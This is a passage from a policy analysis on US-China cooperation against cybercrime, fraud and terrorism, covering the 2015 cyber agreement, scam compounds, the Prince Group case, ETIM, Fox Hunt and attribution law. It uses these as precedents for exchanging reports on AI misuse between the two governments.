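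The intrusions continued even at their low point. Between September 2015 and June 2016, FireEye saw 13 groups break into companies in the United States, Europe and Japan. It could not always tell whether these intrusions broke the promise, because some of what the hackers sought, such as navigation technology, could have helped an army as well as a company.

The Americans became more critical during Trump's first term. *An Update on U.S.-China Cybersecurity Relations* (Segal, 2017) reports that American participants in another round of unofficial talks warned of "backsliding" in November 2017. The following year the US Trade Representative concluded, in a report that helped to justify tariffs, that China was still stealing secrets by hacking. Specialists disagreed. Inside Cybersecurity quoted Christopher Painter, formerly the State Department's cyber coordinator, as saying that the agreement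 still made sense for Beijing, partly because China had made similar promises to other countries. In *CSIS' Lewis* (Mitchell, 2018), James Lewis of the Center for Strategic and International Studies said most people thought the agreement was holding, but the article warned that the trade war could cause it to collapse.

In November 2018, Reuters' *U.S. accuses China of violating bilateral anti-hacking agreement* (2018) reported that Rob Joyce, a senior official at the National Security Agency, was asked whether China was violating the agreement and answered, "We think they are." The Washington Times (2018) quoted him as calling China "well beyond the bounds" of the deal. Joyce had access to secret evidence that Lewis and Painter probably lacked, though he worked for a government in a trade dispute with Beijing. China seems to have reduced commercial theft for a year or two after the agreement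 and then gradually returned to it.

FireEye was counting hackers with suspected links to the state, so its figures don't measure how well the police worked together. The drop in theft still matters for misuse reports. Segal thought that cooperation on anything else in cyberspace would have been nearly impossible if the theft had continued at its old rate. American officials would have trouble defending an exchange of fraud cases with a government while accusing it of stealing from American companies.

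### The stolen personnel records

The most awkward case in the 2015 talks concerned the Office of Personnel Management, the US government's human resources agency. Hackers had stolen sensitive records of some 22 million current and former federal employees. American officials suspected China's Ministry of State Security soon after the theft became public in June 2015. The records could help a foreign intelligence service identify American officials and find out who had debts or secrets.

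Shortly before Xi's visit that September, Chinese police quietly arrested a few hackers. The Washington Post revealed the arrests in October, and they appeared to be a response to an American request about thefts from companies. Krebs on Security pointed out that Beijing had arrested hackers under American pressure before. On 2 December, the day after the ministers' first meeting, Xinhua reported that an investigation had found the personnel breach to be a criminal case, not the state-sponsored attack the Americans had suspected. According to SC Magazine's *China announces it arrested hackers connected to OPM breach*, China was now blaming the breach on the people it had already arrested over the corporate thefts.

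American officials did not know what to make of the arrests. One told the Post that they could not be sure the people arrested were guilty, and that China had a history of arresting people for things they had not done (Poplin, 2015, *China Claims OPM Hack was "Criminal"; Arrests Hackers It Says were Responsible*). As another reason for doubt, Nextgov's *China has arrested alleged OPM hackers* (2015) noted that criminals usually sell what they steal, but nobody had seen the OPM records for sale on the black market.

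Both governments may have been partly right, because hackers who work with the state without belonging to it could be classed as either criminals or spies. Some American officials thought the hackers might be contractors for the Ministry of State Security who had acted on their own, knowing that the ministry would want the data. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Top Five Cyber Policy Developments of 2015* adds that security experts with contacts among Chinese hackers believed the arrested men had supplied malicious software to the army but were not part of it.

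This arrest settled nothing because the Americans had no way to check it, although an arrest is normally the best answer police can give to a tip. In the Xingtai fentanyl case, Chinese police seized drugs, identified American customers and let foreign reporters attend the verdict. If Beijing answered a misuse report by announcing that it had caught the hackers, American officials would need comparable evidence, such as the suspects' names and a copy of the malicious software found on their computers, especially if they had originally suspected the Chinese state.

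### How a scam compound works

Online fraud raises less suspicion of this kind, since few people think either government runs dating scams. Much of this fraud comes from scam compounds, guarded blocks of offices and dormitories that are often in border towns in Cambodia and Myanmar. The owner typically rents space to several fraud companies and provides guards, internet connections and protection from the local authorities. In parts of Myanmar, armed groups provide that protection.

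The companies recruit workers with advertisements for well-paid office jobs abroad. Some recruits know what the work is, but others arrive to find that guards take their passports and that they owe their employer for the journey. Managers may beat workers who bring in too little money, or sell them to another compound.

The most profitable scheme, an online courtship that ends in a fake cryptocurrency investment, takes weeks. Once the worker has won the victim's trust, the victim opens an account on a trading website that the company controls and sees large but imaginary profits. The company may let the victim withdraw a small sum, which makes a larger deposit seem safe. When the victim asks for the rest, the company demands a tax or a fee. By then it has moved the money through a chain of cryptocurrency wallets.

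Chinese people were among the first targets, and they still lose a great deal of money. In September 2026 the Ministry of Public Security announced 257 arrests in a case that police in the north-eastern province of Jilin had opened in January. The gang invented investment projects, hired programmers to build fake apps and mainly targeted the elderly. The police put the suspected funds at more than 6 billion yuan, or about $888 million. They caught 101 people in China and the rest with help from Laos, Singapore and Cambodia, according to Xinhua's *Chinese police dismantle transnational fraud ring with 257 suspects detained* (2026). The suspected funds equal about a tenth of all the investment scam losses that the FBI recorded in 2025.

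### Two separate campaigns

China's main method has been to find suspects abroad and bring them home. Since 2023 it has worked with Myanmar to break up four large criminal gangs in Kokang, a region on the Chinese border. In roughly the first nine months of 2026, other countries, most of them in South-East Asia, arrested and returned more than 20,000 suspects. As the police have closed compounds there, gangs have moved to the Middle East, Africa and Central America. Chinese police followed some of them to Madagascar, which sent back a first group of 50 suspects on 8 September. These figures come from Xinhua's *China, Madagascar launch first joint operation against telecom fraud* (2026).

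Beijing also wants to lead international work on the subject. In September 2026 it started an alliance against telecom and cyber fraud with 46 founding members, meant to support joint operations and intelligence sharing. *China to launch international alliance against telecom and online fraud* (Liu Jianing, 2026) reported the plan in July. The Ministry of Public Security also funds Operation First Light, Interpol's campaign against fraud. The 2026 round led to more than 5,800 arrests and intercepted $293 million, according to Interpol's *Over 5,800 arrests, USD 293 million intercepted in global fraud bust*.

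In September 2025, the US Treasury imposed sanctions on the people and companies behind several large scam compounds in Myanmar and Cambodia. The FBI has also tried to reach victims before they lose everything. Its Operation Level Up has warned nearly 9,000 people since 2024 and prevented an estimated $562 million in losses, according to Fox 5 DC's *Crypto scam networks targeting Americans dismantled in global sting, 270+ arrested*.

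American critics accuse Beijing of protecting only its own citizens. In December 2025 China's Ministry of Public Security offered 200,000 yuan (about $28,400) for information leading to the arrest of any of 100 top scammers, all wanted for schemes "targeting Chinese citizens". The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress and is usually critical of Beijing, called the crackdowns by China and several of its neighbours selective and often political in *Protecting Americans from China-Linked Scam Centers* (2026). It argued that they had not stopped the industry from growing.

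Like the FBI and many other police forces, China's police put their own country's victims first, but the effect on Americans could be serious. A gang that leaves Chinese people alone has less to fear from China's police, who have caught the most scammers, and an AI model that writes fluent English makes it easy for the gang to target Americans instead.

### The operation in Dubai

The two countries worked together on an operation in Dubai in late April 2026. It broke up at least nine scam centres that had used fake cryptocurrency investments to cheat Americans of millions of dollars. Dubai's police arrested 275 of the 276 suspects, including three whom prosecutors in San Diego had charged. The IRS's *Coordinated takedown of scam centers leads to at least 276 arrests* (2026) described the cooperation between the FBI, Dubai's police and the Chinese Ministry of Public Security as "unprecedented".

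Dubai's police led the operation, which they called Tri-Force Sentinel. Most of the suspects came from South-East Asia, and the police said they belonged to three criminal syndicates, according to Zhou in *US and China in 'unprecedented' cooperation against scam centres in Dubai*. Because the arrests took place in a third country, neither Washington nor Beijing had to send the other a suspect or let foreign investigators work on its soil, which probably made it easier for them to cooperate. It also makes the case weaker evidence of direct exchange between them, since both could deal with Dubai's police, who had their own investigation.

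The timing also helped, because Trump was due in Beijing about two weeks later and both governments had reason to want good news. Timing helped in several drug cases as well.

When Xi told Trump in November 2026 that cooperation against telecom and online fraud had "yielded positive results", he was probably thinking mainly of the Dubai case. It was the only fraud case on a list of the year's joint achievements that the Ministry of Public Security published in July, which appears in Xinhua's *China-U.S. law enforcement cooperation yields tangible results* (2026). Xinhua was still using Dubai as its example of cooperation with the United States in late September. The other items on the list were drug cases and three handovers of fugitives. The United States handed over one person wanted for drug smuggling and another wanted for kidnapping and murdering Chinese citizens abroad, while China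 returned an American wanted for violent crimes.

Xi's claim is therefore true, but it is based on one operation. The 276 arrests were a success, but they are equal to a little over one per cent of the number of suspects China brought home from other countries that year.

### Chen Zhi and the Prince Group

The largest fraud case of the period shows how badly the two governments can hinder each other. Chen Zhi, a Chinese-born businessman, built the Prince Group into one of Cambodia's biggest companies, with interests in property and banking. In October 2025 American prosecutors charged him with running a network of compounds where captive workers carried out investment scams. The United States and Britain imposed sanctions on the group at the same time. The company denied wrongdoing.

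The prosecutors also announced that they had seized about 127,000 bitcoin, then worth some $15 billion. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission calls it the largest forfeiture action in American history. If a court approves the forfeiture, the United States could use the money to repay victims, keep it, or do some of both.

The indictment embarrassed Beijing as well as Chen. Prosecutors alleged that the Prince Group had bribed officials of the Ministry of Public Security and the Ministry of State Security for protection and advance notice of raids. If this is true, some officers of the Ministry of Public Security, which receives American drug tips, had been selling the kind of information that a misuse report would contain.

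In November 2025, China's National Computer Virus Emergency Response Center, a state agency, responded by suggesting that the United States had stolen the seized coins years before it charged anyone. The agency argued that they were the same coins that hackers had taken in December 2020 from LuBian, a bitcoin-mining business connected with Chen. The coins then lay almost untouched until mid-2024, when someone moved them to new addresses that analysts later identified as belonging to the US government. The agency reasoned that ordinary thieves would have spent the money, so the hackers probably worked for a state.

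Anyone can check part of this by following the bitcoin payments on the public record, and private analysts had described the LuBian theft before the Chinese agency did. But the record doesn't show who moved the coins. American agents might have taken them in 2020, as the Chinese agency implied, or might have got them later from the thief, from an informant or by exploiting the same weakness. The prosecutors did not explain at the time how they had obtained the keys, which left room for the accusation.

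In January 2026 Cambodia arrested Chen and sent him to China, although the United States had indicted him and held the bitcoin. Chen could tell American investigators how the compounds worked and which officials took bribes, so Beijing may have good reason to keep him away from them. Chinese victims might have a claim on the bitcoin, but they would have to make it in an American court.

Three months later the FBI and the Ministry of Public Security were working together in Dubai, despite the bitter dispute over Chen's case, in which one side alleged bribery and the other alleged state theft. Cooperation was easier partly because nobody involved in the Dubai case was as rich or as well connected as Chen.

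### Which precedent fits AI-enabled fraud

The work on scam compounds is the better guide to fraud with AI, mainly because the crime is the same. The network in Cambodia that OpenAI described ran the same schemes as an ordinary compound but used ChatGPT for some of the writing. Police still have to find a building and arrest the people in it to stop such a network, often in a country where neither the FBI nor the Chinese police can make arrests themselves. American and Chinese officials have now done this together once.

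The 2015 agreement was much more demanding, because the same ministers were responsible for catching private fraudsters and for arguing about theft by the state. Their meetings ended when overall relations deteriorated. The agreement is the better guide to AI-assisted hacking, where an answer from Beijing may be as hard to believe as the one about the personnel records.

In January 2025, Dennis Wilder, a senior fellow at Georgetown University, was not optimistic about any agreement on cyber matters unless "each side sees real danger", according to Georgetown University's *Combatting Cybercrime* (2025). Fraud also comes closer to meeting that condition, because scammers have given both governments plenty of evidence of danger. Segal had made a similar point in 2016, when he listed keeping hacking tools away from non-state actors among the two countries' shared interests but found it "very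 difficult" to turn such interests into practical cooperation. The Dubai operation is some evidence against his pessimism, but it does not refute it, because it was a single operation led by a third country's police.

Among the gangs in the scam compounds, Beijing has worked hardest against those that cheat Chinese people, so its police would have less reason to act on a report about a ring that deceives only Americans. Washington might get a better response if it could show that the ring also had Chinese victims. An AI company might be able to supply that evidence, since the scammers' prompts would show which languages they wrote in.

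The 2015 agreement, however, is more useful than the fraud campaigns as a guide to how the two countries could share information. The hotline took eleven months to set up, and at the same pace the AI incident channel would start working in August 2027. Most of the known messages went by email, and many concerned counterfeit websites, which investment scammers also need. Under the same rules, officials could have shared a list of fake trading sites that a gang had built with an AI model's help. They could send such lists every week without waiting for ministers to meet.

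## Why did counterterrorism cooperation stay limited?

The United States and China can easily exchange a list of fake trading sites because both consider the people who run them criminals. They had more trouble agreeing on who was a terrorist. After 11 September 2001, each said that terrorists had attacked it and promised to help the other, but Beijing mainly wanted action against Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people from Xinjiang in north-western China. American officials accepted some of Beijing's accusations, then came to think that it was also calling peaceful critics terrorists. The two governments would similarly disagree about whether some uses of AI count as misuse.

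### The talks after September 2001

Chinese experts came to Washington for a first meeting two weeks after the September 11 attacks. That December, Francis Taylor, the State Department's counterterrorism coordinator, went to Beijing, where the two sides agreed to consult twice a year and set up a working group on terrorists' finances. According to *U.S.-China Counterterrorism Cooperation* (Kan, 2010), a history written for Congress, the finance group first met at the US Treasury in May 2002, and China also let the FBI open an office in the American embassy, which the United States had wanted for years. The FBI's attaché arrived that September.

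These contacts improved relations, which had been poor since an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided in April 2001. Their effect against terrorists is less clear. James Kelly, a senior State Department official, said in December 2002 that the United States was sharing information "to an unprecedented extent but making judgments independently". But no well-documented case from those years compares with the Xingtai drug raids. When the FBI's Thomas Fuentes visited Beijing in June 2007, he was still asking for more information, and the bureau was assessing whether China's claims about terrorists were valid.

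The U.S. assessment had become harsher by 2014, when the State Department's *Country Reports on Terrorism 2013* called China's cooperation "marginal, with little reciprocity in information exchanges". Chinese spokesman Qin Gang replied that China was itself a victim of terrorism and had always valued international cooperation against it, according to People's Daily Online's *China refutes U.S. annual counter-terrorism reports* (2014).

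China suffered serious attacks in 2014, and the United States accepted three of them as terrorism. In March, eight people with knives killed 29 others at a railway station in Kunming. Bombings at a station and a market in Urumqi, the capital of Xinjiang, killed another 40. American investigators asked Chinese police several times for background on arrests reported in the Chinese press, but learned little, according to the U.S. State Department's *Country Reports on Terrorism 2014* (2015). Disagreement over what counts as terrorism therefore can't fully explain the limited cooperation. Chinese police also withheld details of terrorism cases, perhaps because those details would have let foreigners examine how they were policing Xinjiang.

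Violence in Shache County, Xinjiang, in July 2014 also shows why the Americans wanted details. Chinese state media reported that 37 civilians and 59 terrorists died. Some residents said the violence began as a protest over the detention of women and girls who refused to take off their headscarves. Outsiders could not check either version because China generally kept journalists and observers from investigating. Beijing complained that the United States applied a double standard when it declined to call every such incident terrorism.

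### The listing of a Uyghur group

The longest dispute was over the East Turkestan Islamic Movement (ETIM). Many Uyghurs call Xinjiang East Turkestan, and China blames ETIM for attacks meant to make the region independent. Taylor said in Beijing in December 2001 that the United States did not regard "East Turkestan" forces as terrorists, although American troops had captured some people from western China who were involved with al-Qaeda in Afghanistan. The next month, China published a report accusing ETIM and other groups of attacks in the 1990s and linking them to Osama bin Laden.

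In August 2002 Deputy Secretary of State Richard Armitage announced in Beijing that the United States had designated ETIM a terrorist group, which allowed the US government to freeze the group's assets. The United Nations added ETIM to its sanctions list on 11 September 2002 at the request of China, the United States, Afghanistan and Kyrgyzstan. In 2004 the United States put the group on its Terrorist Exclusion List, which bars members and supporters from entering the country.

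Kelly said that the Americans had acted on their own evidence that ETIM had links with al-Qaeda and had attacked civilians, "not as a concession to the PRC". The US embassy also suggested that ETIM had planned to attack the American embassy in Kyrgyzstan. Critics suspected that the decision was a political favour. When Armitage announced it, he had thanked China for its support at the Security Council. JURIST's *House subcommittee questions Uighur terrorist classification* (2009) reports that the government was criticised at a House hearing that year for relying too heavily on questionable Chinese intelligence. The timing is consistent with a bargain but doesn't prove one. Over the following years, the United States refused to designate any other Uyghur group.

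The evidence on ETIM's attacks is poor. The UN Security Council's summary of reasons for the listing, *Eastern Turkistan Islamic Movement*, attributes 140 deaths to incidents that include an explosion at a railway warehouse in Urumqi in May 1998. But Kan found that Xinjiang's leaders had described 1998 as a year without major violence, and that Chinese officials did not mention ETIM in public until after September 2001. A small armed group probably did exist, though it is much less certain that its members did what China said they had done. Uyghurs who had been at a camp in Afghanistan remembered the group's leader, Hasan Mahsum, whom Pakistani troops killed in October 2003.

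China's first public list of wanted terrorists, issued in December 2003, shows why relying on another government's labels is difficult. Mahsum was at the top, although he had died two months earlier. China also listed the East Turkistan Information Center and the World Uyghur Youth Congress as terrorist organisations. The Youth Congress merged into the World Uyghur Congress in 2004, and six members of the US Congress spoke at the merged group's assembly in the Capitol in May 2009.

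### The interrogations at Guantánamo

*Exploring the Nature of Uighur Nationalism* (Kan, 2009) described the American dilemma as how to get China's help without becoming complicit in its crackdown on Uyghurs. The American military faced this dilemma at its prison at Guantánamo Bay, Cuba, where it held 22 Uyghurs captured in Afghanistan and Pakistan. In September 2002, it let Chinese officials question all of them during a visit of seven to ten days. American personnel woke detainees every 15 minutes the night before, according to the Justice Department's inspector general.

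In the hearing transcript *Chinese Interrogation vs. Congressional Oversight* (House Committee on Foreign Affairs, 2009), the chairman said that all 22 detainees had told consistent stories of threats by the Chinese visitors. The detainees also said that Americans had given the Chinese their files, which included their real names and those of their families. *Three Uighurs Talk About Chinese Interrogation At Guantánamo* (Worthington, 2009) reproduces a statement in which a former detainee, Abu Bakker Qassim, recalled that Americans had promised confidentiality. If the detainees were right about the files, China's security services learned which families in Xinjiang had a relative at Guantánamo.

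The Pentagon said that foreign delegations came to make sure their nationals were treated humanely and to help the Americans understand who the detainees were. It is normal to ask a suspect's own country to identify him, but these men had fled their country's government, and the Americans had good reason to know how that government treated its Uyghur opponents.

In June 2008 a federal appeals court rejected a military tribunal's finding that a Guantánamo detainee named Huzaifa Parhat was an enemy combatant. The tribunal had decided that he was "affiliated" with a Uyghur group "associated" with al-Qaeda and the Taliban. It had relied on classified American documents that did not identify their sources, and Parhat offered support for his claim that several key statements came from the Chinese government. When a file doesn't record where an accusation came from, officials who receive the same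 accusation from elsewhere may mistake the one on file for independent confirmation. Three months after the ruling, the U.S. government conceded that none of the 17 Uyghurs still at Guantánamo was an enemy combatant.

China demanded the return of the Uyghurs held at Guantánamo Bay as terrorism suspects and opposed their resettlement elsewhere. The United States refused to send them to China, where they might face torture, but would not let them settle in America either. It asked more than 100 countries to take them. Albania accepted five in 2006, and Bermuda, Palau and Switzerland later took another twelve. The last three left for Slovakia in December 2013, about a decade after the Pentagon began clearing most of the group for release.

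### The removal of 2020

In November 2020 the United States removed the East Turkestan Islamic Movement (ETIM) from its Terrorist Exclusion List. DW's *US removes China-condemned group from terror list* (2020) quotes a State Department spokesperson as saying that there had been "no credible evidence" for more than a decade that the group still existed. By then China had detained more than a million Uyghurs and members of other minorities in camps. The United States accused China of using counterterrorism as a pretext for repression, while China described the camps as vocational centres.

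Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman Wang Wenbin called ETIM a terrorist organisation recognised by the Security Council. He said the United States had co-sponsored the UN listing and then "flip-flopped", exposing its double standard (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of China, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Wang Wenbin's Regular Press Conference on November 6, 2020*, 2020).

Wang had a point about the consistency of US policy. In April 2009, the US Treasury sanctioned Abdul Haq as leader of the East Turkistan Islamic Party, which Kan treats as another name for ETIM. The Treasury accused him of ordering attacks on Chinese cities that were to host the Olympics. By 2020, American officials distinguished between ETIM, which they believed no longer existed, and the Turkistan Islamic Party, which they described as a violent extremist group in Syria and Afghanistan. Chinese officials use the names interchangeably.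 The United States also kept its older financial sanctions on ETIM to comply with the UN listing, according to the U.S. State Department's *Country Report on Terrorism 2020*.

The United States objects to how widely China uses the name East Turkestan Islamic Movement (ETIM). The U.S. State Department's *Country Report on Terrorism 2023* called ETIM a broad label that Beijing applies to many kinds of Uyghurs, including non-violent activists. China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, said in September 2023 that attempts to smear "justified counterterrorism efforts" in the name of human rights would find no support. Sean Roberts, a scholar at George Washington University, told Radio Free Asia that he thought the 2002 listing had done most of the damage (*US Drops ETIM From Terror List, Weakening China's Pretext For Xinjiang Crackdown*, 2020). Washington removed ETIM from its own terror list, but the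 group stayed on the UN list.

### Fugitives and critics

Governments can use ordinary criminal charges, like terrorist labels, to pursue political opponents. China began Operation Fox Hunt in 2014 to bring back people accused of corruption and other economic crimes. It has no extradition treaty with the United States, so it depends on American deportations or on persuading suspects to return. Christopher Wray, then the FBI director, said in 2020 that the operation also targeted political rivals, dissidents and critics.

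That October, American prosecutors charged eight people with acting for China in a campaign against a former official from Wuhan who was living in New Jersey. The group had brought his elderly father from China to press him to return. Later, two men left a note at his house saying his wife and children would be all right if he went back and spent ten years in prison. In 2023 a jury in Brooklyn convicted three men, including Michael McMahon, a former New York police sergeant who had helped find the family. McMahon said he thought he was working for a private company that wanted to recover stolen money. Trump pardoned him in November 2025.

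China says that Fox Hunt pursues fugitives from justice and that its officers respect international law and other countries' sovereignty. Many targets may well be guilty. In 2016 the United States sent back Yang Xiuzhu, the first name on China's list of 100 wanted economic fugitives. The case of Guo Wengui, a businessman who fled China and became a loud critic of its leaders, makes it even harder to see Chinese charges only as persecution. Beijing accused him of fraud and bribery, and he called the charges political revenge. In July 2024 an American jury convicted him of defrauding his followers, who had lost more than $1 billion.

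Interpol, the international police organisation, has had to judge similar accusations when handling *red notices*, which are requests to police worldwide to find a person and hold them for possible extradition. Interpol's constitution bars it from political, military, religious or racial matters, but its staff must rely heavily on what the requesting country tells them. In 2018 Interpol deleted a notice that China had obtained against Dolkun Isa, a leader of the World Uyghur Congress whom Beijing calls a terrorist. In 2021 Moroccan police detained Idris Hasan, a Uyghur computer engineer, because of another Chinese notice. Interpol cancelled that notice within weeks after receiving new information, but Morocco held him until 2025. China says it uses Interpol properly to catch criminals.

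An AI company's records could be as useful as an Interpol red notice to someone hunting a critic, because they may show where a user lives. If Chinese police wrongly accused a ChatGPT user of fraud and an American official replied with the user's address, the user or their relatives could be in danger. This is one reason to limit personal data in misuse reports. American officials would need to see evidence of a victim and a loss before replying.

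### Which AI crimes both governments recognise

Police partly solve this problem through *dual criminality*, the rule that one country helps another only if the act would be a crime in both. The 2000 legal assistance agreement between the United States and China lets either government refuse a request that fails this test or concerns a political offence. The table applies the same idea to AI.

| Use of an AI model | Would both governments call it a crime? | What they might still dispute |
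|---|---|---|
| Making a toxin to kill people | Yes, and both have joined treaties against such weapons | Whether a scientist's questions show criminal intent |
| Breaking into a bank's network | Yes | Who the intruders were working for |
| Cloning a relative's voice to obtain money | Yes | Very little, if there is a victim and a payment |
| Leaking government documents | Each would prosecute leaks of its own secrets | Whether to protect the other's secrets |
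| Evading internet censorship | No, since China restricts the tools and the United States has funded them | Whether the tool was also used for hacking |
| Publishing false news | Sometimes in China, but rarely in the United States | What is false, and who decides |
| Criticising a government or calling for independence | Often in China, but not in the United States | Whether the speaker also planned violence |

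The uses in the first three rows harm people in ways that police in either country can recognise. Qi argued for cooperation on specific high-risk uses of AI, giving hacking and biological misuse as examples, and thought this narrow approach could work "without requiring broader consensus on political values".

Officials would have to look at what a suspect did and ignore the name of the offence. In 2017 a Chinese court sentenced Deng Jiewei to nine months in prison for selling software for getting round China's internet controls. The charge was supplying tools for illegally controlling computer systems, which an American investigator would take to mean hacking. American officials have also complained that China's definition of "cyber terrorism" is unclear.

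The United States and China agree on only part of what counts as terrorism. A plan to bomb a station is a crime in both countries, but the receiver learns very little from a report that merely calls someone a terrorist. The two governments could even disagree about people whom both distrust. One Claude user tried to spy on Uyghur units in Syria. Many of the fighters in those units came from the Turkistan Islamic Party, a group that American officials describe as violent extremists, yet Anthropic classed the attempted spying as misuse.

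False news would divide the governments more often, because there is so much of it. In May 2023 police in Gansu province said they had detained a man surnamed Hong for using ChatGPT to write false reports that a train crash had killed nine people. He apparently wanted the advertising income. Chinese law punishes people who disturb public order by inventing reports of disasters, whereas the American constitution protects many false statements unless they involve something like fraud or defamation. Trump also signed an order in January 2025 that accused the previous administration of censoring Americans under the guise of fighting "disinformation", so his officials would find it difficult to help China police false news.

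Proposals for cooperation often mix the two kinds of misuse. Chan listed fabricated news and malicious rumours alongside biological weapons and attacks on banks. Dong Ting of Tsinghua University made the fullest case for cooperating against disinformation in an essay for *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* by Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026). Dong observed that the subject had barely entered the two countries' AI talks and usually came up as an accusation. A fabricated video can cause a diplomatic crisis within hours, while experts may need days or weeks to examine it.

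Dong proposed that governments consult for a few hours before they respond politically to such material. Dong also proposed that they make their technical labels for AI-generated content compatible, so that either side could trace a video made with the other's tools, and that they publish more official records in a form that AI models can read. Dong thought the first concern should be stability, "not truth itself", which avoids much of the argument over whose account is correct.

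The consultation could work for a forged video of a general announcing an attack, since both governments would want to know quickly that it was fake. The proposal on official records is more political. Dong wants AI models to have credible sources on subjects such as Taiwan, but the two governments' records contradict each other on those subjects, and Americans might call the Chinese records propaganda. Traceable labels are also risky because they could identify whoever made a satirical video about Xi, as well as forgers.

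## Would each government blame the other's nationals or proxies?

Police can act on a report about a fraud ring without asking whether a government is behind it, but a break-in at a power company might be the work of thieves or of an intelligence service. If Beijing told Washington that a criminal gang was responsible for such a break-in, some American officials would suspect it of covering for its own spies. Chinese officials would have similar doubts about an American report, and both sides could cite real cases to support their suspicions.

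### Machine, person and sponsor

*Attribution* is a judgment about who carried out an act and on whose behalf. Investigators usually start with the machine or account the attack came from, then look for the person who used it, and then ask whether that person was working for someone else.

Investigators can often easily find the machine an attack came from, but the attacker may have been working through it from somewhere else. In August 2026 the FBI shut down QScan and QTRouter, two hacking platforms that it said a company in Nanjing had run. QScan searched the internet for poorly protected home routers and security cameras and infected thousands of them. QTRouter then passed attacks through those devices, so a break-in directed from China could appear to come from another country or from near the victim. The operators had exploited devices in more than 130 countries, according to *US takes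 down alleged Chinese hacking tools used against Federal Reserve* (Greig, 2026).

Accounts with AI companies can be misleading in the same way. Anthropic described a criminal who obtained a victim's access key for an AI service and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations, so anyone who looked only at the account would have blamed the victim.

Investigators often rely on attackers' mistakes to link a machine to a person. A French-speaking data thief in the same report exposed several passwords and the address of a computer that the operation ran on. The FBI traced the internet addresses used in a 2019 attack on NASA to locations and email accounts in China.

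The sponsor is the hardest to identify because computers don't record who is paying the hackers. Investigators consider which victims the hackers chose and whether anyone tried to sell what they took. A contract, an informant or an intercepted message might be better proof, but governments rarely want to show such evidence to a rival.

AI has also made it harder to tell who is behind an operation. Investigators used to assume that a long, skilful campaign against many victims needed a state's resources. Anthropic wrote in September 2026 that sophistication was no longer a reliable sign of who was responsible, since lone criminals and activists had run campaigns that would have taken a skilled team a year earlier.

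People sometimes tell a model whom they work for. Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026) reports that Anthropic found a single consultant in Mali using Claude to build a surveillance system for the national security authorities. An outsider who saw only the consultant's internet traffic might have taken it for a private project. But users also lie to models, so a prompt that names an employer can suggest whom the user works for but can't prove it.

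Misidentifying the sponsor of a cyberattack can be dangerous. In February 1998, while the United States was preparing for possible air strikes on Iraq, intruders broke into American military computers. Some of the traffic came through the United Arab Emirates, and officials suspected Iraq. The intruders turned out to be two teenagers in California and a young Israeli who had helped them.

### When a private act becomes a state's

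International law's own test for sponsorship is in the *Draft Articles on the Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts*, which the International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, completed in 2001. Under Article 8, a private group's conduct counts as a state's if the group acted "on the instructions of, or under the direction or control of, that State". Mačák, a legal scholar who applied the article to hacking, argues that instructions, direction and control are separate standards, so meeting any one of them could make a government responsible.

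Lawyers have argued most about how much control makes a government responsible for a group's acts. The commission's commentary, reproduced in the ICRC's *International Law Commission Report*, discusses the case that Nicaragua brought against the United States over the contras, rebels whom Washington had financed, trained and armed. In 1986 the International Court of Justice ruled that this support did not make the United States legally responsible for the contras' crimes. For that, it would have needed effective control of the particular operations in which the crimes were committed. By that standard, a government could train and pay hackers without being legally responsible for everything they did.

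Article 11 covers a government that acknowledges private conduct and adopts it as its own. Iran's leaders did this by praising and prolonging the occupation of the American embassy in Tehran after students seized it in 1979. The article is of little use against hackers, because a security service that quietly buys stolen emails does not acknowledge the theft.

A *proxy*, in the ordinary political sense, is a private person or group that acts for a government or with its tolerance. This is wider than Article 8, since a government can tolerate a gang without directing it. An American official who calls a group a Chinese proxy and a Chinese lawyer who denies that China is responsible for it could therefore both be honest.

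Tolerance might break a different rule, that a state must not knowingly let others use its territory to violate another state's rights. The International Court of Justice stated this rule in 1949, when it held Albania responsible for mine explosions that had killed 44 British sailors in Albanian waters. The court did not find that Albania had laid the mines, but it concluded that Albania must have known about them and had failed to warn the ships.

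Governments disagree about how far this duty applies to hacking. In 2015, a UN group of experts that included Americans and Chinese agreed on a voluntary norm that states should not knowingly let their territory be used for hacking. France and Germany, among others, treat the duty as binding law. The United States has said it does not see enough state practice to support that view.

The argument affects misuse reports because the duty depends on knowledge. Suppose the FBI told Beijing that a gang in Hunan was using an AI model to rob American hospitals. Beijing could no longer claim ignorance, and if it did nothing, Washington could cite the report against it. A cautious Chinese official might prefer not to be told. A second UN group, again with American and Chinese members, tried to reduce this worry in 2021 by agreeing that notifying a state of an attack from its territory does not in itself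 make that state responsible. The two governments could repeat that statement in the rules for their own channel.

### Hackers with two employers

Applying the law requires finding out whether a government gave an order, which can be hard because many hackers work for a government on some days and for themselves on others.

The best-known example is a Chinese hacking group that security companies call APT41. FireEye reported in 2019 that the group spied for the Chinese state and also robbed video game companies for profit. The group spied roughly during Chinese office hours and did much of its work on games late at night. In September 2020 American prosecutors charged five Chinese men over break-ins at more than 100 organisations. They alleged that one of the men had boasted of being close to the Ministry of State Security and had expected it to protect him.

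The Chinese company i-Soon sold hacking as a service. According to *10 Chinese Nationals Charged With Large-Scale Hacking Of U.S. And International Victims* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York), it worked for at least 43 bureaus of the Ministry of State Security and the Ministry of Public Security between about 2016 and 2023. It charged them roughly $10,000 to $75,000 for each email inbox it broke into. Its victims included American government agencies, newspapers, a religious organisation and the foreign ministries of four Asian governments. Sometimes a ministry asked for a particular target, and at other times i-Soon chose the victim itself, then tried to sell the data to different bureaus.

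If these allegations are true, the hacks that a ministry ordered were probably Chinese state acts under Article 8. The speculative hacks are harder to classify, because nobody instructed i-Soon to carry them out, but it probably would not have done so without a ministry to sell to. A report that called them private crime would be legally defensible but misleading.

The case also complicates sharing information with the Ministry of Public Security, which receives American drug tips and would be the natural recipient of many misuse reports. Two of the ten people charged in 2025 were officers of the ministry, and all ten were at large when prosecutors announced the charges. The ministry is so large that the officers who buy stolen emails may never meet those who investigate fraud. But an FBI agent with a sensitive tip about a hacker would have to wonder whether the hacker was one of the ministry's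 suppliers.

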